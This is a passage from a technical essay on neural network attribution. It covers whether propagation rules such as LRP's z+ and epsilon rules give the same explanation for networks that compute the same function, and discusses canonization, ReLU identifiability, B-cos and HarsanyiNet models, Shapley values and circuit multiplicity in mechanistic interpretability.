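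- Positive rescaling: multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves its summands in later units unchanged. Its own incoming summands all grow by λ, which cancels in the shares of the ratio, γ and z+ rules. Under the ε rule, the share becomes λzᵢ/(λz + ε), which is the share that would result from replacing ε by ε/λ. With ε = 1 and x = 1, the network h = x, y = h gives x a contribution of 0.25, and the network h = 10x, y = h/10 gives it 0.45.
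- Splitting a unit: suppose two copies of h replace it, so that 3h becomes h + 2h. The copies' summands have the same sign and the same total as before, and both copies pass back their contributions in the same proportions.
- Adding units that cancel: suppose two copies of a unit join an existing layer, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Under the ratio and ε rules, they receive opposite contributions and pass them back in the same proportions, so the effect is zero. The γ and z+ rules treat the positive weight differently from the negative one. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ − x₂ at (1, 9), x₁'s contribution falls from 1 to 0.1 under the z+ rule, and to 0.18 under the γ rule with γ = 1.
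- Collapsing linear layers: the ratio rule gives the same result by Landecker's theorem, and the earlier two-layer forms of x₁ + x₂ show that the other three rules can change.
- Folding normalisation: the ratio rule gives the same result because the value of the intermediate sum cancels. With ε = 1, the unit 6 − s gives −1.67 and −0.42 before folding and −2 and −0.5 after. For the other two rules, take s = 2x₁ − x₂ and a normalised output of s + 2. At (2, 1), folding raises x₁'s contribution from 3 to 3.33 under the z+ rule, and from 3.43 to 3.64 under the γ rule with γ = 1.

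Canonization restores agreement between two equivalent networks only if it turns both into the same network. Folding does this for a network with batch normalisation and its folded version. The two-layer networks that compute x₁ + x₂ contain no normalisation, so folding leaves them unchanged and the z+ rule still gives them different contributions.

We could also collapse all adjacent linear layers. The z+ rule would then give the same contributions for every linear network that computes x₁ + x₂. At (5, −2), it would assign 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, although they add 5 and −2 to the output. So canonization can make a rule consistent across equivalent networks without making it faithful.

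The choice of standard form is also a convention. One could instead reverse the folding and write every unit as a sum followed by a separate shift. For 2x₁ − x₂ + 2, the z+ rule would then give x₁ a contribution of 3, compared with 3.33 under folding. Both conventions are consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer either.

Products raise the same issue. You et al. place their result about multiplication alongside earlier work on how LRP handles ReLUs and batch normalisation. Their two ways of computing x₁x₂x₃ share an obvious standard form, a single product of three factors. Dividing its output of 24 equally gives each input 8, regardless of the original bracketing. Rewriting linear attention in this form would mean writing out every product of a query entry, a key entry and a value entry, which would lose the speed advantage of regrouping.

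### Canonical forms for ReLU networks

The single layer is a strict canonical form for linear networks because exactly one such layer computes each linear function. If we had a canonical form for every ReLU network, we could make any propagation rule satisfy implementation invariance by converting each network to that form before explaining it.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) rewrites a network with one hidden layer, on a given domain, as a weighted sum of the inputs, a constant and a set of ReLU terms. The function the network computes determines the parameters of this form but not the original weights. When we reverse the direction of a ReLU, the separate weighted sum can absorb the change, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z.

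Without that extra term, even the smallest possible network need not be unique. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The slope changes at three points, and a ReLU of one input can change it at only one, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least three ReLUs. There are two ways to arrange them:

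- Facing right: ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).
- Facing left: ReLU(1 − x) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1).

At x = 0.5, both networks output 0.5. The function there is 1 − x, and the ratio rule gives x a contribution of −0.5 in both networks. The z+ rule gives it 0.17 in the first and 0 in the second. Removing unnecessary units therefore doesn't make the z+ rule consistent. We could agree to face all the ReLUs right, but nothing about the function makes 0.17 a better answer than 0.

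*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) lists simpler sources of ambiguity. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. The paper defines the minimal form as the candidate with the smallest squared length, which is again a convention.

Deeper networks are more complicated. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) call a network's weights and biases identifiable if the network's function determines them up to reordering and positive rescaling. They prove that identifiable parameters fill an open region of parameter space for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units each.

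If a network is identifiable, every equivalent network with the same layer sizes is a reordered and rescaled version of it, so the ratio, γ and z+ rules give all of these networks the same contributions, as the table of rewritings shows. The ε rule does too if we first fix the scale of each unit, for example by giving its incoming weights a total length of 1.

But identifiability applies only to comparisons between networks of the same architecture, so it doesn't cover a version with more layers or extra units. The theorem also doesn't show that trained networks usually fall within the identifiable region, since the "most" in the title refers to architectures. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose weights can still vary continuously in other ways without changing the function. Reducing a deep network to its smallest size therefore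 doesn't always leave a single form.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses a fixed scale for a different purpose.

The paper is about estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are. The standard method gives different estimates for rescaled versions of the same network, and converting each network to a canonical scale removes the difference. The conversion guarantees only that the estimates agree, although they also improved in experiments where the original scale was poor. It doesn't work for networks with normalisation layers, which break the rescaling symmetry.

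### Equivalent networks with different depths

Comparing networks of different depths requires another approach. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translate ReLU networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the logic's axioms can turn one formula into the other in finitely many steps. These steps can rewrite a unit, merge layers or add layers.

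One of their examples is the pair

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which have two hidden layers and one. Both simply output x when x is between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the ratio rule gives x the full 0.5 in both. The z+ rule gives x 0.5 in the shallower network, but 0 in the deeper one, where the outer bias of 1 is the only positive summand and takes everything.

A complete set of rewriting steps does not necessarily provide a canonical form. The formula that Zhang and Bölcskei extract from a network keeps its layered structure, so equivalent networks can have different formulas. We also cannot always test a propagation rule one step at a time, because the intermediate stages of a derivation may not correspond to networks. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) takes a more geometric approach and describes the general structure of the set of equivalent parameters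 as unknown for networks with more than one hidden layer.

Explaining a single output doesn't require a canonical form of the whole network, because the regional formula is already unique away from switching points. Applying the z+ rule to that formula would give consistent explanations, but it would ignore the hidden layers, and people use the z+ rule for how it behaves there.

Networks built from tanh units, which map any number into the range from −1 to 1, have far fewer equivalent forms. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that, under certain known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture and differ only in the order of their units and in sign flips, which reverse the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A flip reverses the signs of both a unit's incoming summands and their total, so the shares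 stay the same under the ratio and ε rules, and these rules agree on all such equivalent networks. The γ and z+ rules can still give different explanations, because a flip turns positive weights into negative ones. For tanh, the ratio rule doesn't equal gradient × input, so its agreement here depends on there being so few equivalent networks.

### Models that are linear at each input

One can also train a network whose contributions are easy to read, instead of rewriting a trained one. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with B-cos units, which have no bias and a weight vector w of length 1. Each unit computes the weighted sum w·x and multiplies it by |c|ᴮ⁻¹, where c is the cosine of the angle between w and the input x, and B is a fixed constant. The unit therefore responds most strongly when the input points in the same direction as the weights.

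At a given input, the cosine factor is a number, so we can multiply it into the weights. Each layer then becomes a matrix that depends on its input. The product of these matrices is W(x), and the network's output is W(x)x. The contribution of xᵢ is its coefficient in W(x) times xᵢ, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

FaCT also inserts a sparse autoencoder between layers. This small network represents the signals as a combination of a few active features, which the researchers call concepts. Its encoder has no biases either, so each concept's activation divides exactly among the pixels, and each class score divides exactly among the concepts. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

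The autoencoder reproduces the original signals only approximately, and the later layers use its reconstruction, so the model with concepts computes a different function from the B-cos network without them. Adding the autoencoder therefore isn't canonization. The contributions explain the new model, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that its accuracy on ImageNet remains competitive.

The decomposition isn't unique, even though its contributions add up exactly to the output. In x₁x₂, treating x₂ as the coefficient gives x₁ all the credit, and treating x₁ as the coefficient gives x₂ all the credit, just as freezing one factor does. Even a linear function has this ambiguity if its coefficients may depend on the input. For example, x₁ + x₂ equals (1 + x₂)x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂. At (2, 1), the first form gives contributions of 2 and 1, and the second gives 4 and −1, but both pairs add up to 3.

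The B-cos architecture settles the ambiguity by always treating the cosine as part of the weights. Even for one unit, this can assign zero contribution to an input that affects the output. With B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8, with contributions of 1.8 and 0. But x₂ lowers the output by turning the input vector away from the weight vector, and setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3. Gradient × input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8 and show that x₂ lowers the output.

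The B-cos contributions accurately describe one way of writing the model's calculation, but they don't follow from the function alone. Two equivalent models may therefore have different contributions, even though each model's contributions sum exactly to its output.

### Shapley values in one pass

In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed a network around the Shapley value, an attribution that does depend only on the function and the baseline. Calculating it directly requires running a network on every combination of present and missing inputs, which means more than a million combinations for 20 inputs.

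The design uses Harsanyi interactions, which measure the effect of a group of inputs beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, x₁ alone gives 1 and x₂ alone gives 3. Together they give 7, so their interaction is 7 − 1 − 3 = 3. Each interaction is split equally among its inputs, and an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. Here x₁ gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, and x₂ gets 3 + 3/2 = 4.5.

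HarsanyiNet makes each hidden unit represent such an interaction. Each unit depends on a group of inputs, and its value is 0 if any input in the group is missing. To do this, the network sets the unit's weighted sum to 0 if any of the earlier units that feed it is 0, then applies a ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units from every layer.

After one ordinary run of the network, we divide each unit's term in the output equally among the inputs in its group. Adding up each input's shares gives its exact Shapley value. Equal splitting works here because a unit loses its whole value when any input in its group is missing, whereas it failed in linear networks because a sum can keep part of its value when one input is missing.

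Two equivalent HarsanyiNets must give the same attributions, even if their units differ. For each group of inputs, the summands of all the units that depend on exactly that group add up to the group's interaction, and the function and the baseline determine that interaction. The attributions match as long as the networks give the same output on the input being explained and on every version of it with some inputs replaced by the baseline, even if their outputs differ elsewhere.

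This guarantee applies only to networks built in this way, so it doesn't cover a network already trained with a different architecture. The restriction also allows some strange functions. For example, a unit can output x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are positive and 0 when either is zero. At (5, 0.001), its output is 5.001. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each input has a Shapley value of about 2.5. Gradient × input gives 5 and 0.001, because the gradient is 1 for both inputs. Each method gives the same attributions for every equivalent network, so implementation invariance is no reason to prefer one over the other.

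## Should an explanation depend only on the function?

Canonization makes sense only if equivalent networks should get the same explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan made this an axiom, and critics of LRP often assume it. But the axiom needs to be justified, because Landecker wanted explanations to follow a network's logic, and two networks that compute the same function can have different logic.

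### The case for the axiom

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* proposed in 2016 that a network's function alone should determine its attributions. A year later, Sundararajan and colleagues gave a short argument for this, which we can write in three steps:

- Attribution assigns the credit for an output to the input features.
- The output depends only on the input and the function.
- So the way a network implements the function should not affect the credit.

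They also think an explanation shouldn't change just because training started from different random weights. A network often has more weights than its function needs, so different settings of the weights can give the same function, and the starting weights may affect which setting training reaches.

Some of this comes from economics, where cost-sharing methods divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. Economists start from a function that gives the cost for any set of demands. How that function is calculated doesn't matter, so invariance holds automatically. Integrated gradients correspond to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

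The axiom also fits Sundararajan and colleagues' aim of understanding a network's input-output behaviour. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, they considered reading a network like a program, but judged this too hard because the reasoning is spread over so many units. They probed the network with altered inputs instead. At the end of their 2017 paper, they acknowledged that they had not addressed the logic the network uses.

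### Credit for an output, or an account of a mechanism

The premise that the output depends only on the input and the function is true almost by definition. Rounding complicates it slightly, because networks that are mathematically equal can give different outputs. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, x₁ + x₂ − x₂ gives 0 instead of 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 100 million, because the first sum loses the 1. A network that computes this expression is therefore not equivalent, as it actually runs, to one that returns x₁, so the axiom doesn't apply to them.

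The conclusion also needs the premise that credit can depend only on what the output depends on. Someone who wants to know how the network reached its output can reject this premise. At (1, 9), the networks x₁ and x₁ + x₂ − x₂ both output 1. Deleting the unit that holds −x₂ changes the second network's output to 10, but the first network has no such unit. A description of the mechanism should differ between the two because it has to predict the effects of pruning, editing or retraining the network.

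The point about training has the same weakness. Training may have reached one set of weights rather than another by accident, but the engineer has to work with those weights.

Researchers who develop propagation methods also say that the explanations depend on the network's structure. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that these methods are "not oblivious to the model which they explain" and build its internal structure into the explanation. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) says that they explain a prediction from a "message-passing point of view" and that the network's structure affects them by design.

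However, the 2022 paper also calls implementation invariance desirable from a functional perspective, and presents canonization as the way to overcome its absence. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the scores were meant to describe the original network's messages, rewriting the network first would discard those messages. Canonization makes sense if the original structure is an unwanted influence on the scores.

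### How people read the scores

Even if the mechanism is a legitimate subject, input scores describe it poorly. An attribution has only one number per input, so it doesn't show which units passed a signal on or where two signals cancelled. When a heat map highlights a region, a reader will normally conclude that the region affected the network's output, which is a claim about the function.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the z+ map of the disconnected photographs looks the same as it would if those photographs had decided the class. A reader therefore cannot tell from the map that the modified classifier cancels the photographs, and would have to look at the two added units to find out.

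The same requirement applies to scores used in medicine. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and suggested that specialists could use the resulting maps to build trust in its predictions and to decide borderline cases. The specialist needs to know whether a lesion changed the grade. A version of the network with its layers merged would give each patient the same grade as the original, so it would be strange if its explanation differed.

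An attribution that depends only on a network's function can still reveal something about its implementation, because the architecture can restrict that function. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* describes a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. Integrated gradients gave five carbon atoms in one molecule identical attributions of 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's single convolutional layer, which was not enough to combine each atom's features fully with those of its neighbours.

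I would put the burden here on anyone who reports structure-dependent input scores.

Those who think an explanation can depend on more than the function should be able to explain what a reader can learn from a difference between the scores of two equivalent networks. Nobody has explained this for the z+ rule on x₁ + x₂.

### Invariance alone is not enough

The implementation invariance axiom can rule out a method, but it is easy to satisfy. A method that gives every input a score of zero satisfies it. So does any method that uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out.

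Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values each use only the function and a baseline, so they give equivalent networks the same explanation, but they can still disagree with one another. For x₁x₂ at (2, 8) with a baseline of zero, leave-one-out gives each input 16, because setting either to zero removes the whole output. Integrated gradients gives each input 8. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 4 along the straight line from the baseline, so x₁ gets 2 × 4 = 8. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 8 × 1 = 8. Shapley values also give each input 8, because whichever input switches from zero to its actual value first adds 0 and the other adds 16, and each input's share is its average over the two orders.

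Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they separate as soon as one factor is squared:

| Method | x₁x₂ at (2, 8), output 16 | x₁²x₂ at (2, 8), output 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 16, 16 | 32, 32 |
| Gradient × input | 16, 16 | 64, 32 |
| Integrated gradients | 8, 8 | 21.3, 10.7 |
| Shapley values | 8, 8 | 16, 16 |

Every row is the same for every network that computes the function.

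Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice of methods with three more conditions. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in the output from the baseline. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their scores. The third condition requires a score of zero for any input the function doesn't depend on. They cite a theorem by Friedman that only path methods always meet all four conditions. A path method works like integrated gradients but can follow a curve from the baseline to the input instead of a straight line. Averages over several paths must also count as path methods here, since Shapley values are such an average and meet the same conditions.

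That still leaves many possible answers. For x₁x₂ at (2, 8), a path that raises x₁ first and x₂ second gives 0 and 16, and the opposite order gives 16 and 0, the same splits that came from freezing one factor. A path along the curve x₂ = x₁³ gives 4 and 12, which is what the ratio rule gave in the logarithm network. So the axiom stops the answer from varying between networks, but the answer still varies over the same range between methods. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the simplest path, and because no other single path always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

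Invariant methods can also fail on real networks. The plain gradient is invariant, but in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* it highlighted pixels to the left of and above a camera in a photograph that the classifier had labelled "reflex camera". Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997. In a language model that gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53, the preceding word "more" had a gradient score of −0.0009 and an integrated-gradients score of 0.66. Both methods are invariant, but only the integrated-gradients score helps explain why the model predicted "than".

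Some information can't be expressed as one score per input. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) use a network that computes XOR, which is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same scores when both inputs are off as when both are on, although in the second case two effects cancel. To separate these cases, they apply integrated gradients to its own scores, which gives a number for each pair of inputs. For the XOR function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each input has a main effect of 0.5, and the interaction subtracts 0.5 from each.

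### What complete and linear methods cannot tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, when the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. In the worst case, someone who uses these methods' scores to infer how a model behaves near an input can do no better than random guessing.

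One input is enough to see why. Compare

f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x − 4ReLU(x − 0.75)

at x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But if we raise x to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. The difference g − f is zero at the baseline and at the input, so it has a score of zero. By linearity, we can add any multiple of it to another function of x without changing the score, while making the slope at 1 whatever we like.

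A score of 1 correctly gives the change from the baseline, so the theorem doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The mistake is to read them as predictions about small changes. The theorem doesn't cover gradient × input, which isn't complete. That method gives 1 for f and −2 for g. Both have the right sign for a small increase in x, but −2 doesn't explain why g rose from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then, often, just running the model again on suitable inputs, which here means trying x = 1.1.

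So agreement across equivalent networks isn't enough to validate contribution propagation. Even if all networks that compute g received the same explanation, a reader could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Networks that agree only on the data

The axiom compares networks that agree on every possible input, but an auditor can check only a sample, usually of realistic inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier, there is another that behaves the same on the data but whose explanations can look however its designer wants. The result applies to gradient methods too, because the data determine the output only along the directions in which realistic inputs vary, and the gradient also has components in other directions.

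This doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the two classifiers are different functions. So satisfying the axiom doesn't protect against someone who wants a biased model to look fair.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the explanation that lies along the directions in which the data vary. Take the earlier functions 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and suppose x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, so the data vary only along (1, 1). The gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the part of each along that direction is (1, 1), so both functions get contributions of 4 and 4 at (4, 4). This prevents the manipulation, but it also hides the fact that the first function ignores x₂. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone will ever run the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ. For images, the method also needs an estimate of the directions in which realistic pictures vary, and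 errors in that estimate carry over into the explanation.

### Does a network have a single mechanism?

The main objection to the axiom was that different mechanisms should be described differently. This assumes we can identify a network's mechanism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, have recently begun to test that assumption.

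Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR. They searched it in two ways:

- Circuit first: find every part of the network that reproduces XOR by itself, then assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to each unit in it.
- Algorithm first: write down a way of computing XOR from logic gates, then look for units that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, swap values in the network and in the algorithm and check that the outputs change in the same way.

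The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

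Some of this multiplicity comes from forcing continuous values into the categories 0 and 1. A unit that computes x₁ + x₂ on binary inputs holds 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the unit is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. The ambiguity is in our summary of the unit, since the network's weights and values are known exactly. The experiment therefore shows that 45,543 summaries, most of them incompatible, pass the field's usual tests, not that the network has 45,543 mechanisms.

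*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a related weakness in two standard tests meant to examine a network's mechanism. The tests can fail to distinguish interpretations that compute the same function through different internal steps. One is the value-swapping test that Méloux and colleagues used. The other, causal scrubbing, replaces values inside the network with random ones that the interpretation treats as equivalent.

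Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. If an explanation only has to predict and control a network's behaviour, several can be equally good. They also accept that they used toy networks, although they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

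Later work found the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. An automated search returned 75 circuits, which differed between common and rare words and even between repeated searches with words of similar frequency. But circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These results suggest that the models handle common and rare words by the same mechanism.

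A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules that did use different components, and their method detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation at individual word positions or among features inside a component, so finer differences may exist.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined 10 papers that make causal claims about network internals. None had a section on the assumptions needed to single out one explanation, and the papers instead supported their claims with good scores on validation tests. Lin and Liu reply that "validation is not identification", and ask researchers to list their assumptions and say how the conclusion would change if one failed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the finding of Méloux and colleagues and examines the consequences for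 explanations submitted as evidence. It concludes that circuit-level evidence isn't robust to reasonable changes in the analysis.

These points weaken the defence of structure-dependent scores but don't refute it. A propagation rule gives one answer for a given network, which is an advantage over a circuit search. But the ratio, γ and z+ rules give different answers for network F at (2, 1). Anyone who says that 1.2 and 1.8 describe the mechanism better than 2 and 1 has to name the fact about the mechanism that 1.2 and 1.8 represent.

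### Contributions of hidden units

Explanations of hidden units must depend on the implementation, because the units are part of it. Networks F and G both compute x₁ + x₂, but their hidden contributions differ, and neither set is a mistake.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) study such contributions in their own right in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Their method, CODEC, computes how much each hidden unit contributes to a chosen output, usually the score of the top class. It can use gradient × activation, the hidden-unit version of gradient × input, but they found this noisy and mostly used integrated gradients. The result depends on the hidden units' values and on the function from those units to the output. It doesn't depend on how the earlier and later layers compute these, so the method still has a limited form of implementation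 invariance.

They applied CODEC to ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each layer, they added up the contributions within each channel, a set of units that respond to the same feature at different positions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these totals from a small number of patterns they call modes, each a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

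An activation, the value a unit holds, is never negative after a ReLU, so a strongly active unit may look important for a class when it is lowering that class's score. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations. Modes built from contributions also matched the image classes more closely than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder was never given the class labels.

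Melander and colleagues then removed channels to test whether the modes had a causal role. For the class "black widow", they took the two modes that correlated best with it and removed the top 2% of channels. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little except black widows. Across the thousand classes, contribution modes identified the channels to remove more reliably than activation modes did.

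This is a better test of a mechanism than judging a heat map, because it changes the mechanism and measures the result. It supports claims about ResNet-50, not about every network with the same function. Even a trivial rewriting of the network affects some of the statistics. CODEC's measure of sparsity is 1 when a single channel makes the whole contribution, as when two channels contribute 4 and 0. Splitting the first channel into two equal copies gives contributions of 2, 2 and 0, and the sparsity falls to 0.43.

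Such differences can be informative for hidden units in a way they aren't for inputs. In the earlier example where u₁ and u₂ both copy x₁, removing u₁ at x₁ = 3 lowers the output of u₁ + u₂ by 3 and that of 2u₁ + 0u₂ by 6, matching its contributions in the two networks. Removing x₁ lowers both outputs by 6.
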